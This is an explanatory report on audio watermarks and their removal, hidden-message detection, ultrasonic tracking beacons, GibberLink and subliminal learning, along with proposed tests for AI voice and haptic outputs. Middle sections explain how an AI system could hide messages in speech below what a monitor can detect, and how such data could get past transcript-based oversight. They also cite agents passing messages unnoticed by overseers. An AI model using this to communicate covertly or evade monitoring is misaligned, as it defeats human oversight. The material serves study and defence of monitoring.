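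One of the most widely tested open systems is AudioSeal, from Meta, which San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, describe in detail. It consists of two neural networks. The first, the generator, takes a recording s and produces a very quiet signal δ of the same length. The marked recording is the sum of the two:

marked recording = s + δ

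The second network, the detector, estimates the probability that the mark is present at each of the 16,000 samples in a second of sound. The average of these estimates shows whether a recording is marked, and the individual estimates show where, so the detector can find a few seconds of synthetic speech inside a longer genuine recording.

The two networks learn together. Training penalizes the generator if its signal would be audible. This penalty accounts for masking, so the generator learns to put the mark where louder speech covers it. Training also penalizes the detector for missing a mark or for detecting one in unmarked sound. Before the recording reaches the detector, the training software damages it with noise, filters, echoes and changes of speed, so the networks learn to use marks that survive this kind of damage.

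AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message, enough to distinguish 65,536 sources:

2^16 = 65,536

In a listening test, people rated the quality of recordings watermarked with AudioSeal at 77.1 out of 100 and the originals at 80.5. The margin of error was about 6 points, so the test did not show that listeners could hear a difference.

### Why a watermark can't have everything

A watermark designer wants the mark to be inaudible, to carry a lot of data and to survive editing. Improving one of these usually makes another worse. A stronger mark survives more editing but is easier to hear, and a longer message leaves less signal for each bit.

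WavMark, an open system from Microsoft, shows how little data fits. It hides 32 bits in each second of sound, but 10 of them only help the detector find where the message starts. The remaining 22 bits a second would take about 36 seconds to carry a sentence of 100 characters at 8 bits each:

(100 × 8) ÷ 22 ≈ 36

Most watermarks therefore carry a short identifier, and any further details have to come from a database.

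Compression is a particular problem because formats such as MP3 discard the inaudible detail where designers would like to hide a watermark. *Audio Codec Augmentation for Robust Collaborative Watermarking of Speech Synthesis* (2024) explains that compression easily removes older watermarks because they often use the same models of human hearing as the compression software.

### What the marks survive

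Newer watermarks withstand ordinary compression well but neural codecs poorly. A neural codec turns speech into audio tokens and rebuilds the sound from them, much as a native audio model does when it generates speech. The rebuilt voice sounds almost the same, but its waveform is new, and the codec isn't designed to reproduce an inaudible mark.

*Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) compared AudioSeal, WavMark and a new system on 1,000 recordings. The table shows how many watermarked recordings each detector caught when set to allow false alarms on 1% of clean ones.

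| Processing after marking | AudioSeal | WavMark | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 96.8% |
| MP3 or Opus compression | 100% | 100% | 87.2–96.9% |
| Room echo | 81.7% | 100% | 25.4% |
| EnCodec, a neural codec | 62.7–99.2% | 0.5–2.5% | 97.9% |
| DAC, a neural codec | 100% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Four other neural codecs | 0.9–2.2% | 0.2–2.2% | 62.6–83.6% |

A detector that flags 1% of clean recordings would also flag about 1% of marked ones if the mark had vanished. The scores for AudioSeal and WavMark in the last row are therefore close to chance.

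AudioSeal's training included EnCodec, which may explain why it does better than WavMark there. The new system was trained with two of the four codecs in the last row and held up fairly well against the other two. MP3 compression and room echo degraded it more than they did AudioSeal, so training a watermark against one kind of damage does not protect it from every other kind.

*Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (2025) also found that neural codecs and noise-removal software reduced detection to near zero for every watermark it tested. These methods caused little loss of sound quality and required no knowledge of how the watermark worked.

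*Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) tested watermarks in speech from the voice model Moshi. Passing the speech once through Moshi's codec removed almost all of the watermarks added after generation. The paper's own method is designed to survive this processing. After eight passes, it still detected 80.7% of the watermarked answers and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the unmarked ones.

In the same experiment, after eight passes through EnCodec, the AudioSeal detector flagged 82.3% of marked answers but also 75.3% of unmarked ones, because the codec had raised the detector's scores for all audio. A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate for unmarked audio processed the same way.

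Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) ran the widest test so far, in *SoK*. They put nine watermarks through 22 types of distortion, and none survived them all. Changing the pitch of a recording defeated every watermark, even when the sound quality stayed high.

Wen and colleagues also played marked recordings through a loudspeaker and recorded them again with a microphone. Most recovered messages were close to random. WavMark and another system, Timbre, survived at close range, but every watermark did poorly from farther away. The experiment used only five recordings for each watermark, so the exact rates are uncertain. The result matters for voice assistants because people usually hear them through a loudspeaker. Someone who records a suspicious phone call on a second device may capture the voice without its watermark.

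### What a missing mark means

Finding a reliable watermark is good evidence that AI produced a recording. Not finding one is weak evidence of anything. The speech may be human, it may come from a system that adds no mark, or processing may have removed the mark. False alarms also matter on a large scale. San Roman and colleagues give the example of a platform that checks a billion recordings a day with a false alarm rate of 0.1%:

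1,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000,000 false alarms a day, if nearly all the recordings are genuine

The EU's AI Act now requires providers to mark AI-generated audio so that machines can recognise it. Systems on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content*, a study for the European Commission, Serra, Araz and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single technique, including watermarking, meets all of the Act's requirements. They recommend combining watermarks with digitally signed information in the file and with software that looks for traces of AI generation. They also point out that researchers have concentrated on removing watermarks and largely neglected forging them. Someone who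 put an AI watermark on a genuine recording could make a real statement look fake.

### How hard a hidden message is to detect

A watermark is a form of steganography whose owner publishes or operates a detector. Someone hiding a secret message, by contrast, wants no outsider to notice that it exists. Christian Cachin's *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (1998) defines this goal exactly.

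Suppose an AI system sometimes hides messages in its speech. Let P(x) be the probability that it produces clip x when it hides nothing, and Q(x) the probability that it produces the same clip when it is hiding a message. Cachin measured the difference between them with the relative entropy, or divergence:

D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

The sum covers every possible clip. With the natural logarithm, ln, D is measured in nats. If D is zero, message-carrying clips are exactly as likely as ordinary ones to have any given sound, and Cachin called the system perfectly secure. If D is at most some small number ε, he called it ε-secure.

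D limits every possible detector. A detector flags some set of clips. Its false alarm rate is the probability that an ordinary clip falls in that set, and its miss rate is the probability that a message-carrying clip falls outside it. Adding the two gives

false alarms + misses = 1 − (share of message-carrying clips flagged − share of ordinary clips flagged)

A mathematical result called Pinsker's inequality shows that the difference in brackets can't be larger than √(D/2). Therefore

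false alarms + misses ≥ 1 − √(D/2)

A detector that guesses at random has a total of 1, and a perfect one has a total of 0. If D is 0.02 for one clip, the total must be at least

1 − √(0.02 ÷ 2) = 0.9

No detector could do much better than guessing. A detector that raised false alarms on 10% of ordinary clips would miss at least 80% of the messages.

For independent clips, the divergences add up. Fifty clips with D = 0.02 each have a combined D of 1, and the limit falls to

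1 − √(1 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.29

A simple case shows why more clips help. Suppose a voice model pauses before its last word in 50% of ordinary clips but in 60% of those with a hidden message, and the clips are otherwise identical. This gives a D of about 0.02:

0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.02

One pause is almost no evidence of a message. Flagging every clip with a pause would give false alarms 50% of the time and miss messages 40% of the time, for a total of 0.9. In 50 clips, an auditor would expect about 25 pauses if the clips carry no messages and about 30 if they do. Raising the alarm at 28 or more pauses gives false alarms 24% of the time and misses 23% of the time. The total drops to 0.47, still well above the limit of 0.29. With 500 clips, it would fall to about 0.02.

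Monitoring many outputs can therefore reveal a pattern that no single clip would. But the auditor has to know what ordinary output looks like, and this changes whenever the developer updates the model. The calculation also assumes that all 50 clips carry messages. If only one in 50 does, the evidence is much weaker.

A sender can respond by hiding less in each clip. For many hiding methods, D grows with the square of the amount hidden, so a sender who uses 100 times as many clips can hide only about 10 times as much data in total at the same risk of detection. Researchers call this the square root law.

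Perfect security would defeat this kind of monitoring, because pooling 50 samples doesn't help if none of them carries any evidence. A person who alters an existing recording usually can't achieve it, because nobody knows the exact probabilities of natural speech. But software can compute the probabilities that a generative model samples from. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) showed that perfect security is possible in theory when the sender and receiver share a model and a secret key. The experiments included a model that generates speech. The researchers set up both ends of the exchange, so the result is not evidence that a voice model would do this on its own.

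### Steganalysis in practice

Audio steganalysis works best when the detector has learned from examples of the hiding method it is looking for. In *RNN-SM*, Lin, Huang and Wang (2018) tested one such detector on compressed speech like that used in internet calls. When the hidden message filled all the available space, the detector was more than 90% accurate, even on clips a tenth of a second long.

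Detection accuracy falls when the message is small compared with the recording, as we would expect from Cachin's definition. It often also falls when the hiding method is new to the detector or the recordings come from a different source than its training data. Synthetic voices are a different source from the human speech in most training collections, so a detector might wrongly flag an ordinary AI voice as containing hidden data.

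Experiments also tend to use equal numbers of clean and message-carrying clips. In real use, nearly all clips would be clean. Suppose one clip in 10,000 carries a message and a detector is right 90% of the time with both kinds. The share of its alarms that are correct would be

(0.9 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0009

Only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real. A detector like this could help an auditor choose recordings for closer study, but a single alarm would not justify blocking a voice system.

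### Removing hidden data without finding it

It can be easier to destroy a hidden message than to detect it. Transcription is the most thorough way to destroy anything hidden in the sound, because the transcript discards the sound. Wen and colleagues came close to testing this when they gave a speech synthesiser the words of a watermarked recording and a sample of the voice, and had it speak the words again in a similar voice. The watermark messages they recovered from the new recording were about 50% correct, the same as guessing.

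Transcription stops data hidden in sound from passing between AI systems only if the receiving system gets the transcript alone. If it gets the sound while a human overseer reads the transcript, the data can get through and the overseer will see nothing unusual. In either case, a message hidden in the choice of words would remain.

Re-encoding the sound with a neural codec is gentler and keeps most of the delivery. The watermark tests suggest that it would destroy many hidden signals, including some designed to survive ordinary compression. But the marks in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* mostly survived, and a secret signal with the same design could too. Re-encoding would also remove many legitimate watermarks, so the developer would have to add a new one afterwards.

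Both methods have drawbacks for the listener. Re-recording speech from a transcript replaces the original tone, laughter and pauses. After removal, an auditor also can't tell whether the audio contained hidden data, so a developer who wants to know should keep the original recording.

### Advertising beacons

Companies have used inaudible sound to send data to people's phones. An ultrasonic beacon is a short signal, near or above the upper limit of hearing, that encodes an identifying number. A shop loudspeaker or a television advertisement plays the signal, and a phone app with microphone access detects the number and reports it to a company. The company then knows that the phone was in that shop or near that advertisement. It can also link a person's phone to their television or computer.

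The Indian company SilverPush supplied app developers with software that listened for beacons in television advertisements. In March 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission sent warning letters to 12 developers whose apps appeared to include it. The software could listen even when the app was not in use and build a detailed log of what people watched. The Commission warned that developers could be breaking the law if their apps stated or implied that they did not collect viewing data. SilverPush had said that no US television programmes contained its beacons, so the letters concerned what the software could do, not a known case of tracking in the United States.

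A year later, researchers in Germany searched for the software on a larger scale. In *Privacy Threats through Ultrasonic Side Channels on Mobile Devices*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2017) reported finding SilverPush's code in 234 of more than 1.3 million Android apps, up from 6 apps in April 2015 and 39 that December.

The researchers also searched for the beacons themselves. They found none in television broadcasts from seven countries, but 4 of the 35 shops they visited in two European cities were playing beacons for a different company, Shopkick. Shopkick's customers open its app to collect rewards for visiting shops, so they have some reason to know that it is working. Users of the SilverPush apps had much less reason to suspect anything. The number of apps with the code doesn't show how many people were tracked, because an app can only detect beacons where they are playing.

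SilverPush said it had already left that business. Phone software has since made secret listening harder. In 2018, Android stopped idle background apps from using the microphone, and Android and iOS now show an indicator when an app is using it. Researchers have also built a browser extension that filters ultrasound out of web pages. Ultrasonic signals still have ordinary uses, such as helping a laptop find the video-conferencing equipment in a meeting room.

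These beacons are the clearest case of a covert signal in widely distributed consumer software. People chose the signal, the loudspeakers and the receiving apps, and no AI model was involved. Many speech models can't produce sound at such high frequencies, but a company could add a beacon to a model's audio afterwards.

### GibberLink

Two machines can also exchange data in sounds that people can hear. In February 2025, the software engineers Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko demonstrated GibberLink at a hackathon in London. In their video, one AI agent phones a hotel about a wedding and another answers. Once the agents establish that they are both AI, they switch from English to rapid beeps.

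The beeps come from ggwave, an open-source program that turns text into a sequence of tones and back. Old telephone modems worked in a similar way. Starkov and Pidkuiko gave the agents the program and told them when to use it, so the agents did not invent the code or decide for themselves to hide their conversation. The video shows the decoded text on the screen.

Anyone in the room can hear GibberLink, unlike a tracking beacon, but they need a decoder to understand it. It isn't a covert signal, although it does create a problem for oversight. A speech recogniser might transcribe the beeps as noise or leave them out, so the written record could stop just as the agents start to agree on a price. An operator could solve this by logging the messages before the program turns them into sound, or by keeping the audio and decoding it later.

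### Traits that pass through unrelated data

No deployed voice model is publicly known to have hidden data in its speech without being asked. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which text-based AI agents could sometimes pass messages that an overseer did not notice, usually after researchers had told them to or rewarded them for it.

Subliminal learning is a different effect that requires no instruction to hide anything and no intention to communicate. Cloud, Le and colleagues described it in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told one language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded outputs that contained anything but numbers, then trained a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls much more often than it had before the training.

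The name means that the training data carry a trait that a reader would not find in them, and does not refer to human perception. The effect depends on the two models being closely related. A student built on a different base model from the teacher generally does not pick up the trait, which suggests that the numbers contain a pattern specific to the teacher's base model rather than a message that any reader could decode.

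Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it comes from LoRA, a common training shortcut. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's parameters, while LoRA keeps them fixed and trains a much smaller set of corrections. A setting called the rank controls how complex these corrections can be.

Nief and colleagues varied the rank in student models built on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Before training, 8.9% of the model's answers mentioned a wolf. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, the figure rose to 50.4% at rank 32 but only to 10.3% at rank 512. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared.

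The effect also depended on the student seeing the same system prompt in training and in the test. Without Qwen's usual prompt in the test, the figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. When both stages used a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, it reached 97.9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and an unreliable way for traits to spread.

Their experiments are strong evidence about the open-weight models they tested, but they leave open whether the effect depends on LoRA in other models. Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI does not publish in detail how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can check whether LoRA was responsible. Cloud and colleagues also reproduced the effect in a small image classifier without LoRA, and proved mathematically that it can occur when a student starts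 from the same parameters as its teacher and takes a small enough step towards the teacher's outputs. The proof shows that LoRA is not essential in principle, but not that the effect will be large after the long training that a commercial model receives.

Other researchers have studied how the numbers carry the trait. One explanation is that a model links certain words and numbers internally, so that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. Another is that the trait depends on the few places in a sequence where teachers with different traits would choose different numbers. Both explanations concern how the trait gets into the data, so they could be compatible with Nief and colleagues' LoRA results, which concern how readily a student absorbs it.

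### From numbers to images, and perhaps to sound

In November 2026, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* that the effect can reach beyond text. They trained student models on number sequences as before, but used a model that could also process images. Of 56 students, 53 came to represent unrelated images as slightly more like the teacher's favourite thing.

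They then used the students to interpret written requests for an image generator. With a student whose teacher favoured cats, the request "My favorite cute creature" produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often. Students whose teachers favoured a colour or an art style had almost no effect on the pictures.

The student mostly seems to pick up the subject but not the teacher's opinion of it. Students whose teacher hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students whose teacher loved cats and 8% for the original model. If so, subliminal learning would be a poor way to pass on a precise instruction. But the results were less clear for other traits, because students of a teacher that hated owls never named an owl as their favourite in the sampled answers.

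All of these students were trained with LoRA, so the experiment does not answer Nief and colleagues' objection. It does offer auditors some help, because Amjith and colleagues could identify the trait in nearly every student by examining how training had changed its parameters. They could identify even traits that never appeared in a student's pictures.

Subliminal learning has not been shown in audio. Amjith and colleagues write that earlier work had covered only language models, and their own training data contained only numbers. Generated speech could plausibly carry a trait too, since many native audio models also predict tokens and developers often train speech models on synthetic speech. But a codec might erase the pattern before a student could learn from it. Testing this would require comparing a student trained on speech from a teacher with the trait to one trained on the same words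 spoken by a teacher without it.

One watermark test suggests that an inaudible pattern can pass from sound into a model. Wen and colleagues trained speech synthesisers on recordings that contained the Timbre watermark, then had them speak new sentences. Nobody added a watermark to the new speech, but the Timbre detector recovered the message with about 100% accuracy, so the synthesisers had learned the mark along with the voice. The other watermarks in the test did not survive the same training. Timbre's mark was also strong, deliberate and present in every training recording, whereas subliminal learning involves a faint pattern that nobody planned.

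## How an evaluation suite can cover non-visual outputs

Testing an AI system's output means deciding what to record, what to vary, who or what judges the result, and what counts as a failure. For voice models, developers have usually varied the user's request, recorded the words of the reply and had a language model grade them. Researchers have tried other ways to record, vary and judge sound and, to a lesser extent, touch, but a suite that combines these methods is still a proposal.

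### What to record

A recording can show changes that a transcript omits. *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-realtime, an OpenAI voice model. In each of 38 scripted conversations, a synthetic user described a mental-health problem over seven turns, sounding increasingly distressed. In the last turn, the user asked the model to become a lasting presence, for example by checking in every day, or to act as their therapist. The researchers ran every script twice, once with spoken replies and once with written ones, and saved the speech as uncompressed recordings.

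The model agreed to the final request in 58% of the spoken conversations and 63% of the written ones, a difference of about two conversations. The change was clearer in the recordings, where the last spoken reply was on average 4.5 seconds shorter, 0.4 words a second faster, 4.7 hertz lower in pitch and 1.5 decibels quieter than the first three.

The wording may explain part of that change, since a reply to a personal request naturally differs from a reply to a factual question. Two safety testers who listened to 30 clips noticed the most warmth in later turns, whereas the researchers' acoustic measure of warmth fell in the last turn. The testers' ratings also agreed poorly with each other. Measurements of pitch and loudness can therefore show that a voice changed, but not how people hear the change.

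A tester who keeps the recording can examine it again when a better judge becomes available. Nobody can recover the sound from a transcript. Storage is cheap, since an hour of uncompressed speech at 24,000 samples a second, with two bytes for each sample, takes up about 173 megabytes:

24,000 × 2 × 3,600 ≈ 173 million bytes

Streaming software and loudspeakers can alter the sound, so a thorough tester would save it both as the model generates it and as it reaches the user's ear. The second recording needs a high sample rate. A microphone that takes 16,000 samples a second can't capture anything above 8,000 hertz, so it would miss a tracking beacon. The tester also needs to note the model version, the chosen voice and the system prompt, since any of these can change the delivery.

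For haptic output, the command log is the equivalent of a transcript, but the same command could produce a soft hum in one phone and a rattle in another. The electrical signal that drives the actuator (the part that moves, such as a vibration motor) can also differ from the command, because the device's software may limit, smooth or delay it. A small motion sensor on the device can record what the actuator did. For a heating device, the tester would record the temperature at the skin and how long contact lasted.

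With all three records, an investigator can find the source of a fault. For example, if a wristband jolts its wearer after a mild command, the actuator signal shows whether the software or the motor was responsible. A transcript would show only what the assistant was saying at the time.

### Same words, different delivery

The most direct way to isolate delivery is to keep the words fixed and change how they sound. *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026) describes an experiment with 24 synthetic sentences. Each came in eight versions, which combined two levels each of pitch variation, loudness and duration:

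24 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 192 clips

Each participant heard all 24 sentences once, three in each version, so any difference in how sarcastic the versions seemed must have come mainly from the delivery.

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same principle to test how models respond to a user's voice. In one task, an adult or a child asks how to drill holes in a wall. The question is harmless from an adult, but a careful assistant would tell a child to get help. The researchers reminded every model that the speaker's voice and the background sounds might matter.

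When asked directly, Gemini-3-Pro recognised a child's voice 83.1% of the time, but it adapted only 39.5% of its replies to a child. Qwen3-Omni recognised the voice 90.0% of the time and adapted 0.5% of its replies. When told in writing that the speaker was a child, Gemini-3-Pro adapted 85.0% of the time. It could detect the cue and produce a suitable reply, but it often didn't use the cue when replying.

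The result was different for anger: Gemini-3-Pro recognised an angry voice 64.3% of the time and tried to calm the speaker in 16.3% of its replies. Stating the anger in writing raised the share of calming replies only to 32.0%, so the model often didn't try to calm the speaker even when it was told about the anger.

VoxSafeBench has good controls. Wang and colleagues checked that each request was harmless on its own and that people could hear the cue. They also repeated several tasks with human recordings, and the average scores changed by no more than 3.2 percentage points. But the benchmark concerns inputs. A language model graded only the words of the replies, so the results don't show whether a model spoke to a child in a suitable tone.

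*SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) tests the generated speech itself. In one set of Chinese tasks, Gemini Audio failed to adapt its reply to the situation in 67 of 190 cases. In about 29 of those failures (43.3%), it overlooked cues in the user's voice. The benchmark measures how well a model uses tone, so a model could score highly and still use tone to manipulate people.

A test for manipulation could record a model speaking the same sentence in different situations and compare the recordings. For example, the model might say "Are you sure you want to cancel?" under a neutral system prompt and again under one that rewards it for keeping customers. A model may speak differently when it reads a set sentence, so the tester should also collect ordinary replies and compare short phrases that recur in them.

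Synthetic speech does not always convey the emotion that a researcher requests. *Hear2Act* (2026) is a benchmark with 480 scenarios that give an assistant the same information through words or prosody. Before testing any assistant, it checks that the difference remains after speech synthesis. A test of outputs needs the same check, or researchers might wrongly conclude that tone has no effect.

### Randomised studies with listeners

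Comparing recordings can reveal that a voice becomes more insistent, but testing whether this influences listeners requires human participants. The best design would randomly assign participants to hear the same words in different tones or to read them. Researchers should measure participants' choices or opinions before and afterwards. For effects that build up over weeks, such as emotional dependence, a study also needs a group that doesn't use an AI system.

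A second script would allow a direct comparison of words and voice, which the main voice experiments lack. One script could give balanced advice and the other could push a product, each spoken in both a neutral and a pressing voice.

Small effects need large groups. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two voices, using the usual 5% significance level. The number of people they need for each voice is

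2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392

Many of the experiments on voice and touch had far fewer participants, so they could have missed a difference of this size.

### Checks on the signal

Software can look for sound at frequencies where a product should produce none. If a speech model can't produce anything above 12,000 hertz but the finished product's audio file contains a signal at 18,000 hertz, something must have added it after the model generated the speech. The cause might be a tracking beacon, a fault or ordinary audio processing, so testers would need to investigate.

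That check can't find data hidden within the range of normal speech. To look for such data, a tester could compare a large batch of recordings with a reference batch from the same model version and look for patterns that nothing in the conversations explains. Developers would have to tell the tester about their watermarks, which would otherwise raise an alarm every time. The comparison still could not find perfectly hidden data.

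To test vibration, the tester can compare the command log with the recorded movement. Two warning signs would be movement without a matching command and a faint pulse that continues while the device should be still.

### Trials of combined outputs

Because the senses affect one another, a product that speaks and vibrates needs a trial of both together. Participants would get the voice, the vibration, both or neither. Suppose 20% of people buy a product with neither output, 24% with the voice alone, 23% with vibration alone and 35% with both. If the two effects simply added up, 27% would buy with both:

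20 + 4 + 3 = 27

The other 8 points would come from the combination. This calculation requires the group with neither output. Hadi and Valenzuela's smartwatch experiment had no such group, so it can't show how the separate effects of the beep and the vibration added up.

Each extra output doubles the number of groups, so three outputs need eight groups and four need sixteen. A tester could limit the trial to the combinations the product uses. Repeating the trial in a noisy room would also make sense, because people rely more on their other senses when they can't hear well.

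### Can AI judge sound?

Large audio-language models (LALMs), which take in both sound and text, can act as audio judges. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) tested whether these models detect unsafe speech. They created 24,000 unsafe dialogues from 100 safe synthetic ones by replacing one turn at a time with an unsafe one. The unsafe turns covered eight categories, such as hate and deception, at five levels of severity.

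Each judge rated the safety of every dialogue from 0 to 1. Ivry and Watanabe measured how far the average score fell at each level of severity and took the smallest fall as the judge's sensitivity. In the main comparison, the text-only model Llama had the highest sensitivity, 0.457, when it read perfect transcripts. The best audio-language model, Audio Flamingo 3, reached 0.280.

Llama lost much of its lead when it used automatic transcripts, and its sensitivity fell to 0.282. The speech recogniser got only about 2% of the words in the unsafe turns wrong, but a single wrong word can remove the evidence of a threat.

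Sound also helped judges with certain kinds of harm. For hate, judges that had both the sound and the transcript correctly ordered about 71% of pairs of severity levels, compared with 54% for judges that had only the transcript. Ivry and Watanabe also tested the judges on audio in which short pieces were reversed, which made the words unintelligible but kept much of the prosody. Tone still had some of its effects on the judges' scores, but for some judges those effects made the scores less accurate.

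The benchmark favours transcripts because the researchers put the harm into the words. It can't show whether a judge would notice an innocent sentence spoken in a threatening way. Both sides of every dialogue were also synthetic, so the results are about the judges, not about real users' inputs or a deployed system's outputs.

The best evidence that sound helps in practice comes from TikTok. In *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether videos and live streams that broke the platform's rules were easier to find from a transcript of the speech or from the sound itself. Their measure, PR-AUC, rises when a system finds more violations with fewer false alarms. A perfect system scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of items that break the rules.

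| Type of violation | Items tested | Guessing | Transcript | Sound, rest of model unchanged | Sound, whole model adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | About 45,500 | 0.12 | 0.447 | 0.488 | 0.554 |
| Violent | 117,403 | 0.08 | 0.559 | 0.562 | 0.580 |

After full adaptation, sound gave a clear advantage for sexual content, but the difference for violence was small and could be due to chance. More than half of the gain for sexual content came from further training of the whole model, and some of the rest may have come from avoiding transcription errors, so the study doesn't show how much the judges gained from tone. It also concerns user-uploaded recordings, which are inputs to the moderation system, rather than speech from an AI assistant.

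*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) tested whether a judge uses tone. The judge heard a user say a sentence in one of two tones and chose which of two assistant replies suited it. The words were the same either way, so a judge that ignored tone would be right only half the time. In a harder task, the judge heard whole conversations and had to work out when the user had become frustrated and why.

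Miller and colleagues also ran an easier version in which the judge heard both recordings and matched each one to a reply. The table shows the best result among the 11 models they tested when the models were prompted to listen for emotion.

| Task | Best model, one recording | Best model, both recordings | Typical person, one recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 65.3% | 91.0% | 63.0% |
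| Whole conversation | 54.5% | 79.4% | 90.0% |

Most of the models scored near chance on both tasks. The high scores with both recordings show that some models could hear the difference, but those scores are weak evidence of how well a model would judge in ordinary use, where it hears only one version. Even when Gemini-3-Pro had identified the emotion and could choose the right reply from a written description of it, it chose the wrong reply to the recording 26% of the time.

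People also found single sentences hard. One of the paper's authors scored 100%, but everyone else scored between 54% and 72%, so a tester should not treat one listener's opinion as the truth. In this study, the cue that changed was in the user's speech, an input. A judge of outputs has a slightly different job, assessing the assistant's tone, and might do better or worse.

### Making audio judges more reliable

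Audio judges can also favour a clip for the wrong reasons. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) examined six of them using pairs of clips. The five judges that could compare clips preferred the louder version of the same recording. People did too, which is a reason to equalise the volume before any comparison. The judges chose a wordier version of the same message 71% of the time, compared with 55% for human listeners. They also chose happy speech over neutral speech 53% of the time, compared with 41% for people.

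When a change in the sound altered a verdict, the judges rarely mentioned that change in their written explanations. An explanation that describes a voice as "natural" or "clear" is therefore weak evidence of what the judge responded to.

Written descriptions can mislead AI judges about what is in a recording. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on recordings paired with descriptions that named the wrong emotion. Five of them identified the real emotion at most 10% of the time, compared with 13% to 47% when they had only the recording. They were much better at rejecting a wrong label for the language, perhaps because they could recognise the language from the audio. A judge of tone should therefore not see another system's guess about the emotion.

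The order of the clips can also affect an audio judge's accuracy. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026) reports that the accuracy of one specialist judge, SpeechJudge, differed by 29.4 percentage points depending on whether the right answer came first or second. Playing each pair in both orders reveals this bias. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that every model it tested preferred longer replies, but GPT-4o-Audio still ranked whole systems much as people did, with a correlation above 0.9. An audio judge may therefore be good enough to compare two models over many conversations but not to decide whether a single clip is manipulative.

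Narrower questions also help. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026) breaks the quality of synthetic speech into features such as intonation, speaking rate and suitable emotion. Safety evaluators could likewise check whether a voice sounds urgent, hurt or flattering, since a manipulative voice can sound natural.

Another approach is to use separate detectors for sounds and words. In *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026), one detector identifies risky voices and sounds while another transcribes the speech and checks the words. The system then combines the results, so it can block a child's voice speaking sexual content even if neither the voice nor the words would be a problem alone. The paper reports 15% better accuracy than Gemini 3 with nearly half the delay.

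The AudioSafetyBench benchmark has more than 10,000 recordings in 17 languages and covers inputs and outputs. It includes harmless clips that might cause false alarms, such as sirens in films. Researchers built or collected the recordings, so the benchmark measures how well a detector works but not how often AI systems produce harmful sounds.

A suite could use text judges for harmful words, specialised detectors for particular voices and sounds, and human listeners for tone. Audio judges could pick out clips for people to hear. Before relying on an audio judge, a tester should give it pairs of clips with the same words spoken in different tones, and compare its answers with those of several listeners.

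### What counts as a failure

Some failures are easy to define because they are failures in any situation, such as a voice that doesn't match the approved one, an unexpected burst of music or a heating pad that exceeds its temperature limit. A silent reply is also a failure. In Kim and colleagues' study, seven spoken replies contained only silence or noise. The researchers reasonably left them out of the acoustic comparison, but someone who had just described suicidal thoughts would have heard nothing useful.

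A tester should define the appropriate tone for the situation in writing before listening. The quieter, faster voice at the end of those conversations might sound cold to a distressed user, while a warmer voice might encourage the user to depend on it. Without a definition, a tester could call either voice a failure after hearing it.

The suite also has to count false alarms, because a detector that flags every emotional voice would make an assistant useless for reading stories aloud. A low rate of bad replies can also be misleading. In VoxSafeBench, the model Kimi-Audio gave few direct answers to angry users who asked about dangerous tools, but most of its other replies were broken or irrelevant.

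Rare failures need many recordings. Suppose a voice model makes a threatening sound in one of every 1,000 clips. The probability of seeing no threats in n independent clips is 0.999^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs this probability to be no more than 5%:

0.999^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

The tester therefore needs 2,995 clips. If none contains a threat, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 clips would contain one under the same conditions. A service with 100 million conversations a week could still have up to 100,000 failures a week.

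The calculation assumes that the judge never misses a threat. If it catches only 70% of them, the tester would detect one in about 1,429 clips and need 4,279 clips in total:

ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0007) ≈ 4,278.1

The clips must also be independent. Three thousand replies to the same ten prompts would show how the model responds to those prompts, but little about how it responds to others.

### Matching tests to risks

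The table lists a proposed test for each main risk. The last column describes the evidence that the risk is real, which is often stronger for experimental devices than for deployed AI systems.

| Risk | Proposed test | Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A voice pressures or flatters people into a decision | Same words in different tones, with randomised listeners | Change in choices or opinions | Moderate; large effects in one small study |
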